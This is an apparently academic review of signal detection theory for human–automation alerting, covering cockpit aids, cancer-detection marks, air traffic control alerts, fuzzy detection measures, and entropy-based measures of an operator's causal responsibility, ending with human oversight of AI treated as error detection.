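Wickens and Colcombe's results fit neither account well. Their pilots took about a second longer to respond with the liberal aid in some conditions, which suggests weaker compliance. But Wickens and Colcombe also estimated compliance from response times to correct alerts, and reliance from response times to conflicts the aid had missed. Both were higher with the liberal aid when its alerts were yes-or-no, although in theory a more liberal criterion should have moved them in opposite directions.

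### Effects on other tasks

The liberal aid in the cockpit experiments reduced the pilots' tracking error from 274 to 245 and raised their d' for conflicts from 1.9 to 3.4. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the lower tracking error to reliance. They could not fully explain the rise in d', which was much larger than the difference between the two aids' own sensitivities.

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the aid that gave false alarms harmed performance on both tasks. The rate of false alarms may account for some of the difference. Wickens and Colcombe's liberal aid gave false alarms for about half of the harmless aircraft, and Dixon and colleagues' aid gave them in 80% of normal trials. Because the tasks also differed, the two experiments can't show how liberal an aid can be before it does harm.

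Neither aid resembles a real system that warns of rare events. About 70% of the alerts from Wickens and Colcombe's liberal aid were true, but only 2% would have been true if one aircraft in a hundred had been on a conflict course. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to rare events, where the "cry wolf" effect could be much stronger.

How an alert is presented also affects the other task. With the neutral aid, pilots who heard a spoken alert had a d' of 2.1, compared with 1.4 for those who saw a coloured border, and both groups tracked equally well. With the liberal aid, spoken alerts had a much smaller advantage in d', and tracking error was slightly higher with spoken alerts (250) than with visual ones (239). The tracking difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that spoken alerts interfere more with tracking as alerts become more frequent.

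A common rule of thumb holds that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time, or people will do better without it. The usual source is a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Wickens and Colcombe, also in 2007, cite that review for a threshold of about 75%, or a d' of 1.35, below which people may keep using an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. For a neutral aid and equally common signals and noise, 70% accuracy corresponds to a d' of 1.05. The two thresholds are close enough that either may serve as a rough summary of laboratory results, but there are good reasons not to treat them as a property of aids in general.

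The crossover depends on how people use the aid and how well they would do alone. The type of error matters too. Dixon and colleagues tested two faulty aids, each right 60% of the time. Operators had a d' of 3.0 without an aid, 2.6 with the aid that missed failures, and 2.0 with the aid that gave false alarms. Only the aid that gave false alarms was clearly worse than none.

The rule can also mislead when events are rare, because it judges an aid by its accuracy. The aid described at the start of this section is right in 95% of cases and would easily pass the 70% test, although 98% of its alerts are false.

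### Likelihood alarm displays

A likelihood alarm display uses two or more thresholds to indicate how likely each alert is to be true. Suppose that the aid in the table above gives a warning when the evidence exceeds 0 and an alarm when it exceeds 1.65. In 100,000 cases, it would give about 100 alarms, half of them true, and nearly 5,000 warnings, 0.9% of them true. The total number of alerts is the same as with a neutral yes-or-no aid, but operators can respond to the alarms at once and leave the warnings until they have time.

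Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), tested alerts that used colours or synthetic speech to convey how likely a signal was. People did a tracking task and a secondary task in which they judged whether four numbers came from a signal or a noise condition. The paper reports that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily increase attentional load. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, however, the alerts did not affect tracking, and helped with the secondary task only when tracking was difficult. The experiment had only four participants, too few for a strong test of the displays.

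Wickens and Colcombe compared yes-or-no alerts with a three-level system and found no general benefit from the three-level system. In the experiment with the neutral aid, tracking error was higher with three levels (282) than with two (265). When tracking was difficult, pilots also responded more slowly to the three-level alerts.

The middle alert level may have been too uninformative to help. It appeared when an aircraft would pass at three or four miles, on either side of the boundary for a conflict. Only about half of these aircraft were conflicts, which was no higher than the proportion among all aircraft. A pilot who received this alert knew that the case was close but had no more reason than before to expect a conflict.

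Likelihood alarms have worked better when their levels differ more in predictive value. In a simulated chemical plant, 60 people processed orders while an aid checked containers for faults. Those with a three-level aid did better on both tasks than those with a yes-or-no aid. They also trusted the aid more, perhaps because a warning of a possible fault doesn't seem like an error when there is no fault.

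### Marking rare cancers

Breast cancer is a rare signal in screening, where fewer than 1% of X-ray images show it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers have proposed that when targets are rare, people require stronger evidence to report one and stop searching sooner. Requiring stronger evidence makes their criterion stricter without reducing their sensitivity, but stopping early can reduce sensitivity because they may never look at the target.

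Computer-aided detection software is meant to reduce these misses by marking suspicious areas of an image. Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks matters. In each of two experiments, 20 students who had learned to recognise the cancers judged 1,000 images under each of two conditions. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 of the images with cancer, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images, so only about a fifth of its marks were on a cancer.

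In the first experiment, the marks either appeared automatically with the image or were available on request after the student had given an answer. With automatic marks, students missed 26% of cancers and gave false alarms on 30% of healthy images. With marks on request, they missed 32% but gave false alarms on 17%. They asked for the marks in only 34% of cases, and did not ask significantly more often when there was a cancer. An aid that operators use only when they feel unsure will not help with cancers they don't realize they have missed.

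The second experiment compared automatic marks with a procedure in which students always gave a first answer, then saw the marks and answered again. Answering first reduced misses from 29% to 21% without a significant change in false alarms. Kunar recommends this procedure as the default for clinics, and notes that American regulators already required readers to view the image alone first. But when the software had marked the cancer correctly, students who answered first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared automatically. They may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

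The signal detection measures give less reason for confidence. Overall d' was the same under both procedures, but the criterion was more liberal when students answered twice, which should have produced more false alarms. Kunar calls the combination puzzling.

The way the experiment scored hits may explain this result. The reduction in misses came largely from images in which the software had marked the wrong place. Students answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the marked area for a cancer received credit for finding the real one elsewhere in the image. In both experiments, students missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place than when there was no mark, as one would expect if some of their hits were responses to the mark. Kunar suggests that future experiments ask people to click on the cancer, which would show whether they had found it.

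## Air traffic control alerts and the limits of yes-or-no events

In Kunar's experiments, every image either contained a cancer or did not, and the experimenter knew which. Air traffic controllers deal with less definite events. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft will soon be too close together, and a minimum safe altitude warning indicates that an aircraft will soon be too low. Both alerts concern events that have not happened yet and that the controller is supposed to prevent.

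In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai examined how American controllers respond to these alerts. In *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), they say that traditional signal detection theory does not fully explain these decisions, because controllers sometimes act independently of an alert or wait to act until they know more.

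### What controllers do about alerts

The Federal Aviation Administration requested the 2007 study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed to have missed an alert or responded to it badly. The researchers compared records of alerts with voice recordings from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. They defined a response as any message to a pilot or another controller that addressed the situation.

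| Type of alert | Alerts examined | No response | No useful information (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

The last column adds the alerts that came after the controller had acted. When controllers responded to an aircraft in a conflict alert, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. When their first response came after the alert, they took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to order a change of course, height or speed. They were probably watching how the situation developed.

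The lack of responses doesn't seem to have been negligence. In a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings, none ended in an operational error, which is a failure to keep aircraft safely separated. Many of the aircraft were on military or training flights whose manoeuvres had been arranged with controllers beforehand. Other alerts were too brief to act on. About 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, but the researchers estimate that a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond.

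The estimates in the last column probably overstate the share of useless alerts. A controller who checks an alert and rightly does nothing may still have learned something from it, and some controllers acted both before and after the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell what a controller knew when an alert sounded. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives the lower percentages in the third column as its estimate of unnecessary alerts.

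Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to classify 497 conflict alerts and judged 47% of them false. Here, too, controllers often acted before the alert. Those at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. This is evidence against Allendoerfer and colleagues' concern, based on research in other fields, that unnecessary alerts make controllers less responsive. But facilities also differ in traffic and staffing, so the comparison can't rule out a "cry wolf" effect.

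An alert about a conflict that exists only in faulty data is a false alarm under any reasonable definition. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa and classified 313 as false. Misaligned position data was one cause of the false alerts.

### Why the four outcomes do not fit

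Allendoerfer and colleagues define a signal as an imminent conflict, in which aircraft will lose separation if nobody acts. The definition is sensible, but once a controller has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a controller turns an aircraft and it passes safely, the turn may have prevented a conflict or may have been unnecessary. An analyst who counted only operational errors as signals would have to classify all 2,053 alerts in the larger sample as false alarms, including any that prevented a collision.

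The early responses are especially hard to classify. Suppose a controller orders a turn and the alert sounds before the radar system has detected the turn. The alert is a hit if judged by the situation before the order, but a false alarm if judged by the situation when it sounded. The controller's action agrees with the alert and could be mistaken for compliance, although the alert did not influence it. The contingent-criterion model cannot describe this case because it assumes that the operator decides after receiving the aid's output.

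Another problem is that a controller who is right to do nothing can still be scored as missing an event. For example, two pilots who can see each other may have taken responsibility for staying apart, but the alerting system does not have this information and issues an alert. If the event is defined as a breach of the normal radar distance, the alert is a hit and the controller's inaction is a miss. If the event is defined as a situation that needs the controller's help, the alert is a false alarm and the inaction is a correct rejection.

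The signal in the model needs to be a state of the world that does not depend on what the controller or the alert system has detected. An alert is most useful when the controller has not noticed a conflict, but if the signal were defined as an unnoticed conflict, the controller would by definition have missed every signal before the alert.

Conflicts also lack a sharp boundary. Parasuraman and colleagues use the American standard for low-altitude cruise flight, which defines a conflict as two aircraft coming within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. But they point out that a controller may treat a separation of eight miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and not worry about six miles in level flight.

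A conflict also has no single moment at which an alert is right or wrong. An alert may identify a real conflict too late for the controller to prevent a loss of separation, which Allendoerfer and colleagues call "hit but late". It may also sound when two aircraft are converging but one is about to make a planned turn, which they call "false alert but early". The system projects the aircraft's paths over a set look-ahead time. A longer look-ahead time reduces late hits but increases early false alerts, much as a more liberal criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms. Counting every hit as a success hides whether the alert left the controller time to act.

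Finally, continuous monitoring has no separate trials, so an analyst must decide how many opportunities for a false alarm there were before calculating a false alarm rate. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of conflicts and gives ten false alerts during eight hours of normal traffic. If each minute is a trial, the false alarm rate is 2.1% and d' is 3.3. If each 12-second radar update is a trial, the rate is 0.4% and d' is 3.9. The criterion also rises from 0.4 to 0.7, which makes the same alarm appear more conservative.

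These trials would not be independent either. Two aircraft converging in one radar update will usually still be converging in the next, and noise in the radar data can make an alert for the same pair stop and start again. The controller and the alerting system also use much of the same radar data, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

### Attention, response rates and other uses of alarms

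In many American terminals, a conflict alert puts red letters beside both aircraft on the controller's display. Because the letters show where to look, the alert can improve the controller's evidence as well as change the estimated odds of a conflict, contrary to one of Meyer and Kuchar's assumptions.

The effect could be large enough to mislead a researcher. Suppose an operator and a neutral aid each have d' = 1, and signals and noise are equally common. With independent errors and the ideal criteria, the operator is right in 74% of cases. If alerts make the operator look more carefully, raising their d' to 1.5 after each alert, accuracy can reach 77%. A researcher who assumes a constant d' would find this operator doing better than the supposed ideal. The model can allow different values of d' after an alert and during silence, but researchers must then measure both.

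Balakrishnan (1998) objects to inferring criterion shifts from response rates. Suppose an observer detects 69% of signals and gives false alarms in 7% of noise cases. The standard formulas give d' = 2 and c = 0.5, which indicates a cautious observer. But if the evidence varies about 2.7 times as much for signals as for noise, an observer whose cutoff lies where the evidence favours neither signal nor noise could produce the same rates. A change in response rates may therefore reflect a change in the distributions of evidence rather than greater caution.

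Researchers can test this with confidence ratings. Truly cautious observers respond "noise" to some evidence that favours a signal, so their hesitant "noise" responses should be more frequent in signal cases than in noise cases. If they are not, it is doubtful that the observers were cautious. However, random changes in how people use the confidence scale could hide a real bias. This objection also applies to the criterion shifts in the dot experiments, which Bartlett and McCarley calculated from response rates. It does not affect their finding that participants made more errors than the aid would have alone.

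People use alarms for more than detection, as Mumaw and colleagues (2000) describe in their work on nuclear power plants. An operator filling a tank might set an alarm to sound at a certain level as a reminder to stop. The operator expects the alarm and already knows what it means, so counting it as a hit or false alarm does little to measure its value. In air traffic control, an alert that comes after a controller has acted may confirm that the action was right. Under the ideal rule, this confirmation has no value unless it changes a later decision.

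### Grading the event

Fuzzy signal detection theory replaces the two states of the world with degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues grade each event by a number s, from 0 for something that is clearly not a signal to 1 for a clear signal. They grade the response by a number r on the same scale, which might represent confidence or the urgency of an action. Each case can then belong partly to several outcomes:

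hit = min(s, r)

miss = max(s − r, 0)

false alarm = max(r − s, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − s, 1 − r).

If an event has a grade of 0.8 and the response is 0.6, the case is 0.6 of a hit because the two overlap to that degree. It is also 0.2 of a miss, because the response was weaker than the event warranted, and it contains no false alarm. The remaining 0.2 is a correct rejection, since the event was partly noise and the response was not a full "yes". The four numbers always add up to 1. If s and r can only be 0 or 1, the formulas produce the ordinary table.

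The hit rate is the sum of the hit values over all cases divided by the sum of the s values. The false alarm rate is the sum of the false alarm values divided by the sum of the 1 − s values. Suppose a second event has a grade of 0.2 and receives a response of 0.4. The two cases together give a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. If the analyst had instead split both scales at 0.5, the cases would have counted as one hit and one correct rejection, which would have hidden the detector's slight underreaction to the first event and overreaction to the second.

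The method therefore deals well with events that have no sharp boundary. A near-conflict no longer has to count as either full danger or none. But the analyst must choose a function that turns the facts into a grade. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest a curve that assigns 1 to a collision, 0.9 to a separation of five miles, 0.5 to ten miles and 0 to about twenty miles. They also give a formula that approximates this curve,

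s = 1 / [1 + (distance / 10)⁵],

but at five miles it gives 0.97 instead of 0.9. Because both versions use only distance, they treat a separation of six miles as more serious than one of eight miles in every situation. Their own example of the controller shows why that can be wrong. A more complex function could include the aircraft's movements and the surrounding traffic, but the analyst would have to decide how much weight to give each of them.

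The scales for events and responses must also match. If s measures distance and r measures confidence, r = 0.8 may not be the right response to an event with s = 0.8. Parasuraman and colleagues advise caution in comparing results from different systems when the match is doubtful, although the method can still compare detectors within one system.

Suppose that events of every grade from 0 to 1 are equally common and that a yes-or-no alarm sounds exactly when the grade is above 0.5. The conventional analysis, with a boundary at 0.5, finds no errors. The fuzzy analysis gives a hit rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 25% and a d' of 1.35, because it treats a full alarm as too strong for an event of 0.6 and silence as too weak for one of 0.4. This result may be useful if operators need graded warnings, but comparing it with an ordinary d' would be a mistake. Masalonis and Parasuraman (2003) sensibly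 used both methods to analyse two studies of aircraft conflict detection.

Fuzzy signal detection theory solves fewer of the other problems. An analyst can lower the grade of a late response, but has to decide by how much. The formulas still add up separate trials, and an analyst cannot tell from them whether a conflict would have happened if the controller had done nothing.

### Replacing sensitivity and criterion

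Bustamante (2007), in *The A-B Signal Detection Theory Model*, objects to the assumption that people compare evidence on an underlying continuum with a cutoff. He argues that in most practical settings people use rules of thumb and decide in less orderly ways. His model replaces d' with a measure of accuracy, a, and the criterion with a measure of response bias, b.

Measures of accuracy and bias do not have to assume normal distributions. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, simple versions are

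accuracy = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

bias = ½ (H + F).

Accuracy here is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate. Bias, the tendency to respond "signal", is the average of the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Unlike d', these measures remain finite when there are no misses or no false alarms. Each also limits the values the other can take. A detector with an accuracy of 0.5 can have any bias from 0 to 1, but one with an accuracy of 0.9 can only have a bias between 0.4 and 0.6.

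In an experiment, Bustamante varied how much a target differed in frequency from a baseline stimulus and how often the target occurred. The results led him to question Green and Swets's claim that detection and response are independent processes. He concluded that his own measures capture the dependence between them more accurately than d' and c.

However, a relationship between sensitivity and criterion does not by itself contradict signal detection theory. When one state is more common than the other, the ideal criterion lies further from neutral as the task gets harder. The theory provides separate measures of sensitivity and criterion, but it allows people's choice of criterion to depend on how well they can detect the signal.

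Giving up the continuum can also make a difference in willingness to respond look like a difference in ability. The two people in Wixted's memory example have the same d' and may differ only in their criterion, but the simple formula gives them accuracies of 0.84 and 0.74. An analyst who doubts the normal model may accept that risk, but still has to define the events and count the trials before calculating either rate.

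### Choosing what counts as an event

Defenders of the standard theory can reply that any evaluation must define the event. A claim that 62% of alerts are unnecessary depends on a definition of "unnecessary", just as a hit rate depends on a definition of "signal". Parasuraman and colleagues make a similar point in defence of fuzzy grades, which they admit can be subjective. A thermostat that turns on the heating below a fixed temperature also depends on someone's judgement of what is too cold.

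This reply makes a convincing case that a definition is needed, but the choice of definition can determine the result. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a proposal by Zabyshny and Ragland to define the dangerous event more broadly, for example as a loss of separation instead of a collision. Losses of separation are more common, so the same alert would have a higher predictive value even if it sounded at the same times. The higher value would be appropriate for a controller whose task is to maintain separation, but it would overstate how often an alert precedes a collision.

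For a system already in use, analysts can define the event to suit the decision they need to make. An engineer checking whether the radar software predicts paths correctly would count an alert as a success even if the controller had already noticed the conflict. A manager trying to reduce interruptions may count the same alert as a failure. If a proposed change makes the system better under one definition and worse under the other, analysts cannot decide whether to adopt it from a single d'.

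## Measuring the operator's share of responsibility

A combined d' measures how well an operator and an aid perform together, but not how much of the result is due to the operator. That question arises after accidents and when a law or policy requires a person to take part in an automated decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use the two-detector model to express the operator's share as a number between 0 and 1.

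The number measures causal responsibility, defined as a person's actual contribution to outcomes. This is distinct from role responsibility (the duties that come with a job) and from legal and moral responsibility. The main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or noise. In one version it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in another it fires unless the operator aborts. The model gives the same result for both because the operator has the same information and makes the final decision in each.

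### Entropy and the ratio

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For the operator's action, X, it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where H stands for entropy, not for a hit rate, and the sum covers every possible action. An operator who acts in half of all cases has an entropy of 1 bit. One who acts in 10% of cases has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because "no action" is usually a safe guess, and one who always acts has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the aid's output, Y.

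The general model covers aids that gather information, analyse it, and choose or carry out actions. It defines the operator's responsibility for the final action, Z, as the entropy of Z given everything the aid has done, divided by the entropy of Z. If the aid only classifies each case and the operator decides, Z is the same as X, and the definition becomes

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

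H(X, Y) is the entropy of the action and the aid's output taken together. (Two later papers print H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator, but the 2018 version reproduces their results.) The ratio is 0 if the aid's output completely determines the action, and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

The signal detection model supplies the probabilities. With d' for the operator's sensitivity,

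P(alert and action) = P(signal) × aid's hit rate × Φ(d'/2 − c(alert)) + P(noise) × aid's false alarm rate × Φ(−d'/2 − c(alert)).

The formula for when the aid is silent uses the aid's miss and correct rejection rates and the operator's other criterion. The aid's sensitivity and criterion therefore enter the formulas through its error rates, and the operator's through the two Φ terms. To calculate theoretical responsibility, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator uses the ideal pair of criteria.

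The table applies their formula to an example not from the paper. Half of all cases are signals, the payoffs are equal, the aid is neutral, and the operator has d' = 1. When the aid also has d' = 1, the operator acts after 82% of alerts and 18% of silences. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X | Y) is 0.69 bits, so the operator's share is 69%.

| Aid's d' | Cases in which the operator overrules the aid | Operator's share | Gain in accuracy over the aid alone |
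|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 69% | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 3.2% | 20% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.03 points |

The operator's share of responsibility falls quickly as the aid improves. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, with signals in 20% of cases, the share is below 20% when the aid's d' is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times as high.

Those figures assume that the aid and the operator have the same payoffs. An operator with different payoffs has good reason to overrule even an excellent aid. When the aid's d' is three times the operator's, the operator's share of responsibility is below 10% if the two thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% if one threshold is more than ten times the other.

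Calling this ratio causal is questionable, because an aid can predict what an operator does without influencing it. Suppose an operator and an aid both have d' = 3 and neutral criteria, and the operator never looks at the aid. They will still agree in 88% of cases, because both are usually right. The formula gives the operator a share of 54%, although the aid affected none of the decisions.

This also contradicts the paper's proposition that the share approaches 100% as the operator's sensitivity becomes many times greater than the aid's. The proof assumes that an operator who ignores the aid acts independently of its output. That is true if the aid is worthless, but with an aid of d' = 1, even an operator who never made a mistake would have a share of only 89%. The ratio is better understood as the part of the operator's behaviour that the aid's output cannot predict.

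### Theoretical, measured and subjective responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality-control inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer. A red or green square showed the aid's classification. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

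Half of the students saw rectangles that gave them a d' of 1, and the other half saw rectangles that gave them a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with two aids, one with a d' of 1 and one with a d' of 2.3. They used each aid for 100 trials, the first 50 for learning. In a second experiment, 30 new students had a d' of 1 and worked with two aids that each had a d' of 2.3. One aid's threshold matched the students' payoffs, while the other's was so liberal that the aid flagged 65% of intact items.

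Measured responsibility is the entropy ratio calculated from the students' actual choices. For subjective responsibility, students rated on a seven-point scale how much they had used the aid, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. In the last column, higher scores mean more responsibility.

| Experiment | Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Aid's threshold | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective (1–7) |
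|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Matching | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Matching | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | Matching | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Matching | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Matching | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3 | Liberal | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the conditions well, including the less obvious result that people take on more responsibility when a good aid has an unsuitable threshold. Its predictions were far off when weak operators had a strong aid with a matching threshold. These students took on more than three times the ideal share and reached a d' of 2.0, although copying the aid would have given them 2.3. They took on the extra share largely by overruling an aid that was usually right, so a high measured share can mean that the operator is making the system worse.

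Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The ratings from the second experiment make this doubtful, since students rated the matching aid's ability at 5.9 and their own at only 4.1. They may have underestimated the gap, but they evidently knew the aid was better. The result resembles the underuse of good aids in other experiments, which self-confidence did not explain either.

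Across the six conditions, measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 with theoretical responsibility and 0.94 with subjective responsibility. Values that rise and fall together can still differ widely, as the gap between 12% and 46% shows. Students recognised in which conditions they contributed more, but the experiment can't establish whether they knew how much, because a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't confirm a share of 46%. Their ratings also depended more on how good the aid seemed than on their measured contribution.

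A separate question asked whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" with the aid. The weak operators answered 4.3 for the strong aid, although they had rated their own contribution at 2.5. After rescaling both sets of answers, Douer and Meyer found the same pattern in both and concluded that people judge others as they judge themselves. But only this question used the word "responsible", and the rescaling removes any difference in level between the two sets. The students may have thought that a person can remain responsible while contributing little.

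### Judging a single decision

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. An entropy ratio cannot show whether ignoring that warning was a mistake, because it describes an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two measures for single past events.

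The first is the operator's share in forming the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability of a signal: one from the aid's output alone, one from the operator's evidence alone, and one from both. The distance between estimates, D, is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The share is

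D(both, aid alone) / [D(both, aid alone) + D(both, operator alone)].

The second measure is how reasonable the chosen action was. It equals e^(U − U\*), which is always 1 for the best action. Here U is the expected value of the chosen action given all the information, and U\* is the expected value of the best action.

In one example, the aid has d' = 2, the operator has d' = 1.5, and 20% of cases are signals. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. The aid reports a signal, but the operator's reading is 1.5 standard deviations below the average for noise. The probability of a signal is 72% given the alert alone, 1% given the reading alone and 8% given both. The operator rejects the alert, but a signal was present.

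The operator contributed 79% of the information, even though the aid is the better detector, because this reading was so extreme. Rejecting the alert had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for accepting it, so the decision to reject it scores 1 for reasonableness. The operator was therefore not at fault, although the decision turned out to be a serious error.

Measuring contribution and reasonableness separately is an improvement on a single share, but the reasonableness measure is flawed because it depends on the units of the payoffs. In the example, accepting the alert scores practically 0, but it would score 0.20 if the payoffs were counted in tens of dollars instead of dollars. An investigator can safely use the measure to identify the best action, but not to say how unreasonable another action was.

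Both measures also require the aid's error rates and the strength of the operator's evidence. Douer and Meyer suggest applying them to the UBS case but do not calculate a result. The operator's evidence may be the hardest input to reconstruct after a real accident.

### Does a small contribution mean little blame?

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the original model to an Israeli cheese factory. An alert there indicates that a milk tank is empty, and the operator responds by flushing it with detergent. A faulty sensor occasionally gives a false alert, but 99.975% of alerts are true. The operator can climb up and check, which costs an average of 750 shekels in lost time if the tank is empty. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank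 is almost certainly empty. The ideal operator therefore always complies, and their share of responsibility is zero.

Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator complied with a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator at the factory assigned the operator in the story little responsibility for the loss, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held that operator responsible. The researchers say this resembles the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character rather than their circumstances, but they describe the five responses as anecdotal.

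The supervisor and managers had a reason to blame the operator that the calculation leaves out. The operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. With the factory's figures, calling about a suspicious alert would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 11 shekels, but calling about every alert would be worthwhile only below 1.3 shekels. Whether the operator deserved blame therefore depends on whether there was some reason to doubt the alert, which can't be determined from a responsibility share of zero.

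Douer and Meyer state that their model describes human involvement and does not recommend any form of it. The model assumes stable conditions and ignores time pressure. But they go beyond description when they warn that operators who contribute little may face unjustified liability, and suggest that their measure could help change the law. Some legal systems do divide damages according to each party's contribution. Even so, concluding that operators deserve little blame because their measured share is small requires a moral argument in addition to the entropy calculation.

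The most serious objection to the entropy measure is that the operator could have prevented the outcome. Douer and Meyer discuss an older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which assigns a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made the difference. If a weapon cannot fire without authorisation, N is 0, and the operator is fully responsible for every strike they authorise. If the aid has a d' of 3, the same operator could have an entropy share of 2%. Douer and Meyer reject the older measure for system design because it leaves out probability and concerns one known event, but that is usually what a court has to judge.

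A small share can also result from negligence. An operator who approves every alert without looking has a share of zero, just like one who has no evidence to look at. Comparing the measured share with the theoretical one can distinguish these cases. In the first row of the worked example, the theoretical share is 69%, so a measured share of zero would show that the operator was not doing the job. Blame then depends on the gap between the two values rather than the size of the share.

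Douer and Meyer's argument is stronger when the ideal share is itself close to zero. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, notes that moral responsibility typically requires both a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. Its participants felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash when they had no meaningful choice. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on can refuse to press it, but has no way of knowing when to refuse.

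Even then, the entropy ratio may understate how much the operator's decisions matter, because it weights cases by how often they occur, not by how much harm they involve. With the strongest aid in the worked example, the operator overrules about two decisions in a thousand, but if those two would have killed civilians, preventing them could be the whole reason for having an operator.

People's judgments of blame do not closely match how much each party contributed. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame. This is evidence about how people assign blame, which may be unfair.

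Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, begin by asking whether a different action would have avoided the harm. They consider an AI system that decides most cases and refers uncertain ones to a person. If the system wrongly decides a case that a person would have got right, they hold the system and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible. If it refers the case and the person gets it wrong, they hold the person responsible, even though the person would have made the same error working alone. That seems harsh if nobody with the same information could have done better. But their approach includes the designer. The entropy ratio separates only the operator's contribution from the aid's, even though people chose the aid's criterion and decided to deploy it.

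## AI advice and human oversight

In Douer and Meyer's model, as in the earlier models of alarms, the signal is something in the world, such as a target or a defective item. Recent work on AI often uses a different signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat a person who oversees an AI system as a detector of the system's errors. An error is the signal, and a sound output is noise. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells errors from sound outputs, and the criterion is how much evidence the overseer needs before reporting an error. Legislation that calls for effective oversight of high-risk systems, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, motivates their work. They argue that oversight cannot be effective unless people detect errors reliably.

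### One response, two classifications

Suppose an AI system reads X-rays for pneumonia and a doctor accepts or overrules each reading. The table shows the four possible cases when the AI reports pneumonia.

| Patient | Doctor's response | If pneumonia is the signal | If an AI error is the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | Accepts | Hit | Correct rejection |
| Has pneumonia | Overrules | Miss | False alarm |
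| Healthy | Accepts | False alarm | Miss |
| Healthy | Overrules | Correct rejection | Hit |

When the AI labels the patient healthy, the two classifications agree, because the AI's only possible error is missing a case of pneumonia.

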